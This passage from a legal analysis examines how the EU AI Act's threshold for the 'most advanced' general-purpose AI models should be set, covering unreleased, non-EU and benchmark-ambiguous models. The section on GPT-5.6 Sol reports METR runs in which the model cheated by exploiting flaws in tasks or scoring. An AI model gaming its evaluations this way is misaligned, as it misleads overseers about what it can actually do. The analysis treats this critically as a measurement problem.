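The Guidelines do not address whether unreleased models belong to the reference set, but some passages suggest that the European Commission treats a model as a general-purpose AI model before its release. In paragraph 31, the Guidelines tell providers to estimate a model's training computation before the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the duty to notify begins then, and the upper-tier duties can also begin before release.

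A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must first be a general-purpose AI model. On the Commission's approach, then, the exception in Article 3(63) cannot cover every model that is not yet on sale. Taken literally, the help desk's advice to notify when "developing one of the most advanced models" even suggests that an unfinished model can already be one of the most advanced.

The duty to notify is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can rest on a forecast. Before the pre-training run starts, the model is only a plan and has no capabilities for other models to match. Early notification lets the Commission supervise a candidate in time, but that doesn't mean the Commission would judge other candidates against that model.

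In paragraph 23, the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and that everything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. This ensures that risk assessment continues after each update, but it also affects unreleased versions. Suppose a company releases a model in March that scores 97 and by June has an improved version in-house that scores 105. If both come from the same pre-training run, they are one model, which has been on the market since March. The exception for research therefore no longer applies to the June version, even though that version is unreleased.

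This is probably the strongest argument in the Guidelines for counting capabilities that no customer can use, although the Commission probably did not intend it. It would not apply to a model from a new pre-training run. A court might also find it artificial to treat a product on sale as having the abilities of a version its buyers cannot get.

There is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to a footnote, the draft threshold was different because it took account of several smaller models that non-commercial groups had trained only for research. The Commission then decided that these were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope" and left them out when it set the threshold. But academic models are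 very different from a company's secret flagship, and being general-purpose is a much lower bar than being among the most advanced.

The Commission's shorthand "most advanced models" does not affect whether unreleased models count, because the Guidelines cannot change the Act's definition. Read literally, the shorthand would include unreleased research models, which the exception in Article 3(63) excludes.

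### What an unreleased leader does to the line

Adding unreleased models to the reference set often removes released models from the upper tier. Suppose the released models score 100, 97 and 94, and the Commission treats every model within 5 points of the best one as "most advanced". The line is at 95, and the models with 100 and 97 qualify. If the Commission also includes an unreleased model that scores 105, the line rises to 100. The model with 97 drops out, although it is as capable as before.

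This need not happen if the line is the lowest score in the group, because adding a model can never raise the lowest score. If the group already contains the models that scored 100 and 97, the line stays at 97 when the model that scored 105 joins. If the Commission then added an unreleased model that scored 96, the line would fall to 96.

The result depends on the existing models staying in the group. If the Commission always counts the top three, the weakest of the three still sets the threshold, but each new leading model displaces one of them.

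| How the Commission sets the line | Released models only | With the unreleased model at 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points below the best model | Line at 95; 100 and 97 qualify | Line at 100; only 100 qualifies |
| Weakest member of a group that keeps 100 and 97 | Line at 97; 100 and 97 qualify | Line at 97; 100 and 97 qualify |
| Third-best model | Line at 94; all three qualify | Line at 97; 100 and 97 qualify |

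Article 3(64) fits best with a threshold set by the least capable model in the "most advanced" group, because a candidate only has to match models in that group. But on the Commission's reading, a model can drop out of the group when more capable ones appear.

The Act's protective purpose gives little support for counting unreleased models, even though they may be the most dangerous ones. A model that scores 105 can be classified without being in the reference set. It exceeds the released models that score 100 and 97, so it has high-impact capabilities if it is a general-purpose AI model. Adding it to the reference set affects only other companies' models, and under two of the three rules in the table it frees one of them from the upper-tier duties.

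The Commission's point about societal adaptation also favours released models, because outsiders have little chance to adapt to a model that exists only inside one company.

Counting unreleased models would also create a bad incentive. A company about to notify the Commission of a model that scores 97 could first publish a score of 105 for a model it keeps in-house. Under the 5-point rule, it could then argue that the 97-point model is no longer among the most advanced. Millions of people might then use that model without the upper-tier safeguards.

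Fairness to providers is a better argument for counting unreleased models. The early date of the comparison makes classification more likely. In the earlier example, a provider forecast a score of 77 in January, when the line was at 76. If the line rises steadily to 85 in September, it will be at about 78 two months after notification. Counting in-house models that are two months ahead would therefore raise the January line to about 78, which would keep the provider's model out of the upper tier.

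But this correction would vary erratically with how much each company reveals about its internal models. It is also unclear whether the Commission can hold a provider to results that a rival keeps confidential. The Commission could correct for the early date more simply by comparing the candidate with released models again when the candidate is released.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with far-reaching hacking abilities, and supplied it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*, a Romanian news article based on Politico's reporting, says that Anthropic picked 12 US-based technology companies as its closest partners. Anthropic also gave access to another 40 organisations without naming them, so some of them may have been in the Union.

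European authorities had much less access than British ones. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published its test results within six days of the announcement. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talks with Anthropic but could not test the model then. Anthropic later invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use its most powerful Mythos model. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July the Commission confirmed the invitation had not yet led to access, following a US export ban. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, though neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration it received.

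Of the three models considered here, Mythos Preview has the best claim to a place in the reference set. It was released, though only to a restricted group of outside companies, which used it to find and repair flaws in important software. The exception in Article 3(63) fits it badly because that work was not development or prototyping of Mythos itself. Mondaq's legal commentary *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose frontier model, so it is not a specialised hacking tool either. The main remaining objection is that all its known customers were American, which matters only if the reference set is limited to models on the Union market.

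The Commission's public statements were about Anthropic's own responsibilities. In April, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier referred to an obligation to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reported. He was describing the code of practice, which Anthropic had signed voluntarily. In early May, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said more cautiously that officials had received a technical briefing and were still assessing the implications "in light of the EU policies and legislation", according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026).

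Three days later, Regnier insisted that Anthropic had to give the Commission assurances and reduce the risks. The Azerbaijani news agency Report quoted him in *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) as saying this was not about having access or not. He also promised the Commission would obtain access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

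These statements suggest that the Commission saw Mythos as a possible source of systemic risk that EU law could cover. They do not show that the Commission would compare another provider's model with Mythos. A spokesperson's answer about Anthropic's duties is also weak evidence for the meaning of Article 3(64).

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal safety tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. The public therefore could not use the model in the Union or anywhere else.

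If OpenAI only tested the model, Article 3(63) excludes it on every reading, because testing a product before launch is clearly development. The plan to sell it doesn't change this. If OpenAI planned to offer the model in the Union, it may have had to notify the Commission while the model was still in training, but that notification would concern the model's status as a candidate.

The result could be different if employees in the Union used a system built on the model for ordinary work, since Recital 97 would then support treating the model as placed on the market. It could also be different if the model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra, which The Next Web says OpenAI released on 3 September, because the two would then be one model under paragraph 23 of the Guidelines. The version number suggests that they are closely related but does not prove it, since companies name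 their models as they like.

Counting GPT-6.1 Astra could have a perverse effect. If it is stronger than the released models, counting it would raise a threshold based on distance from the most capable model. By holding Astra back for safety reasons, OpenAI would then help its competitors keep their own models out of the upper tier.

### The mathematics model

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Anyone, including people in the Union, could read them, but this did not give readers access to the model.

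Supplying a model's output is different from supplying the model. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act can apply to a company outside the Union if people in the Union use the output of its AI system. But under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market only if the system containing it is made available on the market or put into service, and putting into service means using the system in the Union. A mathematician in Paris who checks one of the proofs is using only the system's output.

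Whether the exception in Article 3(63) covers the model depends on what "research" means there. Writing mathematics papers is research in the ordinary sense, so the exception would apply if it includes research done *with* a model. If it covers only work on the model itself, producing hundreds of papers for publication goes beyond it, although OpenAI could reply that it was testing what the model can do.

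Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo distinguishes such research from product development using two tests from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. The first is whether the work happens at laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and the second is whether it aims to improve a product. Pure mathematics easily passes the second test. Pistillo doubts that scale is a good test for AI, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous. But Article 2(6) mainly determines whether OpenAI has duties for the model. It does not change the definition in Article 3(63), so it cannot by itself rule out measuring other models against this one.

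Whether the model counts depends more on how specialised it is than on how many papers it wrote. If it is a general model that OpenAI used for mathematics, it could belong to the reference set under the narrower reading of the exception. If it can do only mathematics, it would not count even if OpenAI sold it throughout the Union, because, like the chess program, it does not meet the generality requirement.

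## Whether models not offered in the EU count

Companies sometimes sell a model in the United States but not in the EU, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude Mythos Preview. If such a model is among the strongest in the world, the threshold for high-impact capabilities may depend on whether it counts as one of the "most advanced" models. Article 3(64) does not mention territory.

### What "non-EU" can mean

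The phrase "non-EU model" covers three situations, and they are not equally controversial.

The simplest case is a foreign developer that sells its model in the Union. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the company is established. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that the systemic-risk rules already apply to developers outside the EU that place a model on the European market. These models can clearly belong to the reference set. Nobody appears to propose counting only European companies' models, which would have put Mistral Large, tenth in the experts' ranking, in first place.

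The rule is nearly as clear for models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when its developer first uploads it to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". This applies even if the model is free, as long as the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A Chinese company that uploads its weights to Hugging Face without restrictions has therefore normally placed the model on the EU market, even if it has no office or paying customer there.

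It is unclear whether a model counts if its developer publishes the weights on a Chinese-language site without European users in mind. The Commission wants its examples read together with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which the test for an online offer is whether it targets users in the Union. A model may therefore not count just because people in the EU can download it. Developers can also block downloads. Durner reports in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the Hugging Face pages for the versions that handle images blocked downloads from the EU.

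The disputed situation is a model that its developer has released elsewhere but withheld from the Union.

### The case for a worldwide comparison

Where a developer sells a model doesn't affect what the model can do, and the Act's wording is consistent with counting models not offered in the EU. The definitions of placing on the market (Article 3(9)), making available on the market (Article 3(10)) and systemic risk (Article 3(65)) all refer to the "Union market". Article 3(64), which refers to the "most advanced" models, comes immediately before the definition of systemic risk but doesn't mention the Union market.

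A model sold only in the United States also fits the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The exception for research, development and prototyping doesn't exclude it if, for example, an American insurer uses it to process claims. Article 3(63) says that a model can qualify "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The more natural reading is that the method of distribution makes no difference, though the phrase might seem to imply that every such model reaches the Union market.

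The Commission's duty to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art adds some support for counting models not offered in the EU, because engineers don't usually use "state of the art" to mean the state of the art in one region.

Existing practice weakly supports the same conclusion. The table by Hobbhahn and colleagues ranks 25 American models, five Chinese models and three from the French company Mistral, and does not list where each is sold. They ran several of the Chinese models through Together, an American hosting company. But they do not discuss whether it matters where a model is sold, and may not have considered the question. A regulator could also use models from around the world to calculate benchmark weights and still choose its reference model from those sold in the EU.

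### The case for a Union-only comparison

Supporters of counting only models offered in the EU can cite Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to general-purpose models placed on the Union market, so "general-purpose AI models" in Article 3(64) could mean only those models. But Article 2 determines who has duties under the Act, and comparing a model with a stronger one not offered in the EU creates no duties for the stronger model's developer, as with unreleased models.

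Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the Union market. A model that nobody in the Union can buy has little reach there, although a criminal abroad could still use it against a European hospital. This seems to give a stronger reason to exclude such models, but Article 3(65) adds the impact as a further condition on top of high-impact capabilities. The legislators would have had less reason to add it if those capabilities already depended on the Union market.

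The best argument for counting only models offered in the EU comes from the purpose of the upper tier, which is to make providers manage the risks of the strongest models. The models Europeans use most directly are the ones on sale in Europe. It would be strange if the strongest model on the EU market escaped these duties because an American company sold a stronger one only in the United States.

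### What happens to the line if the best model stays away

Suppose the world's best model scores 100, but its developer does not offer it in the EU. The three best models offered there score 91, 88 and 84.

| How the Commission sets the line | Worldwide comparison | Union-only comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points below the best model | Line at 95; no model sold in the Union qualifies | Line at 86; 91 and 88 qualify |
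| Third-best model | Line at 88; 91 and 88 qualify | Line at 84; all three qualify |

In both rows, the line is lower when only models sold in the Union are compared. It can never be higher under these two rules, because removing models from a ranking cannot raise its best or third-best score. The lower line brings more models into the upper tier, because weaker models sold in the Union then count as "most advanced".

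The top left result is the most troubling for the worldwide reading. A provider could argue that its model, which scores 91, falls short of the most advanced models, even though no European customer can buy a better one. If this argument rebutted the compute presumption, the Commission would have to designate the model separately. But most of this problem comes from allowing only a small gap behind a single leader. If the third-best model sets the threshold instead, the worldwide comparison still covers the two strongest models on sale in the Union.

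Comparing only models offered in the Union also gives odd results. If every developer with a model above 70 left the Union, a European start-up whose model scores 70 would have one of the "most advanced" models, with duties designed for companies far ahead of it, even though its model had not changed. If one of the stronger models returned, the line could rise above the start-up's model. This is the same problem as with the mediocre writing assistant, but it is more likely here because stronger models only have to leave one market.

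On balance, the worldwide reading is stronger. It doesn't require adding words to Article 3(64), and it prevents one company's sales decisions from changing another's legal status. The Commission could still choose a Union-only comparison to protect Europeans, but it would have to explain why a model well behind the frontier counts as one of the most advanced.

### How often models stay out of the EU

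*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of them (about 41) reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The UK figure was 7%. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases in the EU, about 26%.

Few of these cases would have affected the reference set. GovAI found only one in which the EU had to wait for the top-ranked model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and only the web application was delayed, by 71 days. Developers in the EU could use the model through its API (an interface that lets other software call the model) on the same day as developers in the US. Supplying a model through an API is enough to place it on the market, so Claude 3 Opus was on the Union market from the start.

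The same caution applies to more recent reports. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (October 2026) listed Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots as launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. These are products, and only the model matters for Article 3(64). A company can keep an assistant out of the EU while selling the model behind it to European developers.

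GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the EU and UK mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The data also exclude Chinese developers, so the study cannot show how many strong Chinese models are not offered in the EU.

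### Llama 4: withheld by licence, present in products

Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, looks like a clear case of a withheld model. In its use policy, Meta withholds rights to the model's multimodal versions (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. On the worldwide reading, Llama 4 could still count if it was capable enough.

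The Union-only reading seems to exclude it, but the restriction has a large exception. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on these versions and distribute it in the EU for its European customers to use. The company may even have developers in its EU office work on the product.

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a model used in such a product counts as placed on the Union market once the product is. If a software company in Toronto sells a Llama 4 assistant in Spain, the model is on the Union market despite Meta's restriction, so it is eligible for the reference set under both readings.

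A separate rule determines who has the duties. The original developer is the provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including distribution and use as part of products meant for sale there. Meta expressly permits such products, so it would probably be the provider. If Meta had banned them, the company in Toronto would be the provider instead, but the model would still be on the Union market. A developer that wants to keep its model off that market therefore depends on its customers obeying the ban.

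### Fable 5: withdrawn by order of the US government

Anthropic's Fable 5 raises a different problem, because the model left the market after its release. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls meant to protect national security. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

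By then Anthropic had supplied Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, presumably including many in the Union. If a Union-only comparison includes every model ever placed on the Union market, Fable 5 stayed in it, because Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the *first* making available, which the later suspension could not undo. If the comparison includes only models that customers in the Union can currently use, Fable 5 dropped out for almost three weeks.

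The choice could have mattered to other providers, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Under the second version, a model notified on 20 June might have been compared with less capable models than one notified on 2 July. The US government would then have changed the standard under an EU law, even though neither of those models nor Fable 5 had become less capable.

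Because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere, a worldwide comparison limited to models currently on sale would also have left it out. The two readings would have given different results if Anthropic had been able to keep serving only Americans. GovAI thinks such controls may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, so the readings could diverge for a future model.

### Measuring a model the Commission cannot obtain

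A worldwide comparison is harder to make because the Commission's powers apply to providers, and under Article 3(3) a developer becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market.

The Act fully covers a company that sells in the Union without an office there. The company must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market, although some open-source models below the upper tier are exempt. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91), request access to the model, including its source code (Article 92), and require the provider to withdraw the model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the Union could be difficult, so the threat of losing European customers probably matters more.

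A company that supplies no model to the Union is not a provider, and the Commission can only ask it to cooperate. Many companies will fall in between, selling one model in the Union and withholding a stronger one. The power in Article 92 covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so it does not obviously extend to the withheld model.

The Commission has relied on negotiation. IAPP, citing Politico, reported that in May 2026 it was in talks with OpenAI about access to a model that finds software vulnerabilities. OpenAI already had European customers, so it had a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission. A developer with no business in the Union has less reason to help, and the Commission cannot use the Act to make anyone offer a model in Europe. After the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the EU called for cooperation (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

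Without the developer's help, the Commission could pay a testing company in a country where the model is on sale, or use published results. It can do neither if the developer supplies the model only to customers it has chosen and publishes nothing.

A Union-only comparison avoids most of these difficulties, but the Commission would need to know which models are on the Union market. The Act already provides some of this information by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Anthropic and Mistral include the date they placed the model on the market. The record is incomplete because 20 summaries are still missing.

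How precisely the Commission must measure a withheld model depends on how it sets the line. If the line is 5 points below the best model's score and the withheld model is the best, every point of error in its score moves the line by a point. If the line is the third-best model's score and the withheld model is clearly in first place, the Commission only needs to know that it scores higher than the third-best model.

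## What counts as a recorded capability

If the Commission cannot test a leading model itself, it has to rely on someone else's results. Whether those results count depends on what "recorded" means in Article 3(64). The word could cover only publicly available scores, or also results in a developer's private files. On the broadest reading, it would cover everything the leading models can do.

### The verb in five languages

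The French text in the Official Journal (European Union, 2024) and the European Union's Italian text both use a close equivalent of "recorded". The European Union's Spanish text uses "shown". The German text reproduced in the legal commentary *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025) uses a verb that means "found" or "established".

| Language | Wording in Article 3(64) | Closest English |
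|---|---|---|
| English | "recorded in" | |
| French | "enregistrées dans" | recorded in, registered in |
| Italian | "registrate nei" | recorded in, registered in |
| German | "festgestellten" | found, established |
| Spanish | "mostradas por" | shown by |

"Recorded" can mean written down in a document, as in an objection "recorded in the minutes", or more broadly measured, as in "the highest temperature recorded in Rome". The French "enregistrer" has the same ambiguity. Article 5 of the French text uses it for entering a police face-recognition system in an EU database. That formal sense doesn't fit Article 3(64), because the Act creates no register of what models can do.

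The German and Spanish verbs also appear elsewhere in Article 3, where neither refers to paperwork. The German text uses "feststellen" in point 39 to describe software that detects people's emotions. The Spanish text uses "mostrar" in point 1 to say that an AI system may adapt after deployment, where the English version on the European Commission's website has "exhibit".

The differences would matter if, for example, a company's staff used a model to find a software flaw that no other model had found, but kept no notes. Under the Spanish wording, the model has shown the capability. Under the German wording, a lawyer could argue that the staff established it, at least informally. Under the English, French and Italian wording, it is doubtful that anyone recorded it.

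When language versions differ, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose and general scheme of the rules, so none of the five verbs alone can settle the meaning. But all five versions require that a capability has become known in some way, and none requires publication. The Spanish text also weakens the argument that the legislators preferred "recorded" to "present" because they wanted documentary evidence, since it contains no such requirement.

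### What people learn after release

Recital 111, as the European Commission reproduces it, repeats the word "recorded" and adds that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market or in use.

This sentence distinguishes between what a model can do and what people know it can do. The legislators knew the two could differ and still chose "recorded" for the comparison, which suggests they meant known capabilities. The recital also makes it hard to treat a developer's launch-day scores as final, since the most informative results may come months later from customers.

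A leading model's record can therefore improve without any change to the model. Suppose the weakest of the most advanced models scores 88 at launch, and six months later users find a way of using it that raises its score to 92. A candidate that scores 90 would exceed the recorded score at launch but fall short of it six months later.

The provider of a new model is at a disadvantage because it usually has to notify the Commission before release, when it knows least about the model. The models it has to compare its own with may have been in use for months. If the provider argues that its model falls short of them, the Commission may reasonably suspect that nobody has yet discovered everything the new model can do.

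### Three readings of "recorded"

The table compares the three possible meanings with the wording, the requirement in Article 51(1)(a) to use appropriate technical tools and benchmarks, and the principle of legal certainty. Legal certainty means that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

| Reading | Wording | Article 51(1)(a) | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results only | Possible, but no version mentions publication | Good if the publisher explains the test | Good |
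| Any documented measurement, public or confidential | Good, though narrower than the Spanish | Good | Poor if the results stay secret |
| Whatever a model can do, measured or not | Poor in all five languages | Poor | Very poor |

The broadest reading, which would count unmeasured abilities, is the easiest to reject. The Commission could say that a rival's model can probably do more than any test has shown, and the candidate's provider could not rebut this. Evaluators also could not use benchmarks to compare the candidate with an ability that nobody has observed.

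However, "recorded" describes only the models in the reference set. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in" those models, so the candidate's own capabilities need not be on record. The European Commission's Guidelines draw the same distinction in paragraph 35, which lets a provider use forecast benchmark results for a candidate still in training. A forecast can be evidence of what a model will be able to do, but it is hard to call it a recorded capability.

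Counting only published results is the fairest option for providers, who have to compare their models with something they can see. But it would let developers control the standard. Unless an outside tester published results, a developer could keep its model out of the reference set by publishing no scores, even if thousands of customers knew how good the model was. Developers also tend to publish results from tests on which their models do well. Published scores may be unreliable too, because a company can put a score on a marketing page without explaining how it obtained it. And some published results come from unreleased models, which may not be eligible for the reference set.

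The wording best supports counting any documented measurement, which would include a developer's unpublished results and results from the AI Office's own tests. The European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules for the office's tests. It covers how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission selects independent experts.

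### The problem with confidential records

Suppose a rival publishes a score of 92 for its model, which is the weakest of the most advanced models. A provider whose model scores 89 concludes that it falls short. But the AI Office has tested the rival's model, obtained 88, and kept the result confidential. If the office's result counts as the recorded capability, the provider's model has high-impact capabilities, though the provider could not have known.

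A confidential result that is higher than the published one does a different kind of harm. If the AI Office had obtained a score of 95, a provider whose model scored 93 could have argued that its model falls short. But the provider would not know this, so it would probably accept the classification.

The provider bears the burden of proof, which makes both situations worse. If the records are confidential, a provider that contests the compute presumption would have to prove that its model falls short of results the provider cannot see.

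The provider's right to see its file helps only partly, because a competitor's unpublished test results are likely to count as business secrets, which the European Commission must protect. The provider also sees the file only after notifying the Commission and presenting its arguments, which is too late to help it decide what to argue.

The voluntary code of practice uses a similar comparison between models but is stricter about what a company must know. It lets signatories do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. To use a model as the reference, a company needs sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards, among other things. The code assumes a company has this visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the necessary information, including the parameters.

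Few providers could meet that standard for a rival's closed model. A provider could therefore argue that if published scores are not enough under the code to judge whether two models are similar, the Commission should not expect providers to judge their legal status with even less information. The Commission could reply that the code requires visibility from companies that want to do less work, and that a provider contesting its classification also wants to do less work. In any case, the code is voluntary and does not interpret Article 3(64).

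The best solution is probably for the Commission to accept confidential measurements but publish the threshold it derives from them. For example, it could announce that a model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least 88 on certain tests, run in a certain way, without publishing every result behind that number. Some information would still leak, because the threshold may equal one model's score and competitors may guess which model. But providers would know what they had to measure, and the Commission could still use the best evidence available. Until it publishes a threshold, the Commission should at least avoid relying on results it cannot show the provider concerned.

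### Two scores on the same day: GPT-6 Astra

Even a published result can be ambiguous, because a score depends on the test conditions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores from the same day for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all the environments. The model needs a harness, the software that shows it the environment, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. The lower score came from a standard harness used for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

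OpenAI can reasonably argue for 99.9%, because the model achieved that score and customers who use the same features may get similar performance. The Act also treats tools as relevant to capability, since Annex XIII lists them among the criteria for designation.

For the comparison in Article 3(64), however, 62.7% is the better figure, because a regulator can only tell whether a candidate matches Astra if both models took the test under the same conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation also treats the standard result as the like-for-like one. A candidate that scores 65% with the standard harness would exceed Astra's 62.7% but look far behind 99.9%, even though most of that gap would come from the harness.

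Hobbhahn and colleagues take a similar view of tests in which a model works with tools. They do not require the best possible software around the model, because the regulator needs to find relative differences between models. They would give every model the same three basic tools, for running system commands, running Python programs and editing code. The authority would update this set so that it doesn't lag too far behind common practice.

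If developers train their models to work with particular software, a standard harness favours models whose training happens to suit it. A fairer method might be to test each model with both a standard harness and a customised one, and compare the models separately on each set of results. This would cost more, and the two comparisons could give different results.

### Three time horizons for one model: GPT-5.6 Sol

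METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figures in June 2026 were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring to pass without doing the work.

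Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task properly four times, fails three times and cheats three times.

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | Is the 20-hour task within the horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 out of 10, or 40% | No |
| Leave them out | 4 out of 7, or 57% | Yes |
| Count them as successes | 7 out of 10, or 70% | Yes |

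The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, so scoring a few runs under a different rule can change it a lot. The effect is especially large for long tasks, where METR has little data. METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and does not consider the June figures robust.

Of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours is the best one to treat as a recorded capability, because it gives no credit for cheating and is the only one within the range METR considers reliable. The figure of more than 270 hours includes credit for work the model did not do. Finding a way to trick a scoring program is also a capability, and a worrying one, but it is different from the ability to complete long tasks.

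The low figure probably understates what the model can do, because in some of the runs where it cheated, it might have solved the task properly if it had tried. This supports the 71-hour figure, at least if METR got it by leaving those runs out. But nobody observed the model solving the tasks in those runs, and it is hard to call a capability "established" just because the model might have succeeded, particularly under the German text.

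Providers would have mixed interests in this choice. If GPT-5.6 Sol is being assessed, the low figure helps OpenAI argue that its model falls short. If GPT-5.6 Sol sets the line, the low figure hurts competitors, because a rival with a 14-hour horizon would reach a line at 11.3 hours but not one at 71. A provider close to the line would therefore want generous scoring for the leaders and strict scoring for its own model. The Commission can prevent such inconsistent scoring by fixing one rule for how cheating is scored before anyone runs the test.

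### An unfinished answer: DeepSeek-R1

The experts' table for the Joint Research Centre gives DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for difficult reasoning, a score that is clearly wrong. R1 ranks 31st out of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, ranks fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens, the pieces of words in which a model reads and writes, before submitting an answer. R1 writes out long reasoning first, and if it reaches the token limit before answering, the scoring program gives it no credit.

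The scores suggest that something went wrong. R1 got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, which has four options for each question. A model that guessed at random would get about 25%, as long as it submitted an answer each time.

Other models in the table may have had similar trouble. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, which is one place lower, scored 80.5% on the programming test HumanEval but only 1.5% on GPQA-diamond and 2.4% on the hard mathematics problems. A model that can program that well is unlikely to do so badly on the other two tests. The experts warn that there may be more special cases they have not identified.

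The 7.1% figure comes from a failed test, so it isn't a recorded capability of the model, even though it appears in an official publication. Article 51(1)(a) also requires *appropriate* tools, and a test that stops a model before it can answer isn't appropriate for measuring what the model knows. The definition should therefore use none of R1's figures from this table, and the tests should be repeated with a higher limit.

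If the Commission used the broken result anyway when assessing R1 as a candidate, the technical fault would keep R1 from being classified. If R1 were one of the leading models, the fault would remove it from the reference set. If the Commission instead kept R1 in the set and used its score as the threshold, almost every model in the table would qualify.

### The best result or the typical one?

A model that solves a hard problem without cheating or having seen the answer has shown that it can solve it, whereas a failure may be due to the model, the instructions or the time limit. The R1 case illustrates this difference, which is a good reason to let a better result replace a worse one.

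Using the highest score on record would reward luck. Language models generate text partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. If a model averages 90% and its runs typically vary by two points, the best of ten runs will be about 93%. A developer that runs a test often enough can therefore publish a score that the model usually doesn't reach. If other models are then compared with that score, their providers can more easily argue that they fall short of the most advanced models.

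To deal with this, Hobbhahn and colleagues would fix the test conditions. On multiple-choice, mathematics and simple programming tests, the model would reason in writing before answering and would see no worked examples. Testers would always use the same randomness setting. They would run MMLU-Pro once and report the average of three runs for each of the other three tests. Averaging three runs reduces the random variation in a score by about 42%.

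The experts' procedure does not set a token limit, although the limit was the problem with R1. Their proposal allows for a single ready-made software package with all the tests, which could include a limit high enough for reasoning models. If the regulator chose a limit to suit one year's leading models, it would have to recheck that limit when new models wrote longer answers.

"Recorded" could sensibly mean a model's average result in a valid test, with the candidate and the leading models tested under the same conditions. A later test with better conditions could replace that result. Article 3(64) does not spell this out, but the Commission could do so in a delegated act. It expects to use such acts to specify the tools and methods for assessing high-impact capabilities (Guidelines, paragraph 28).

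### When a provider wants a low score

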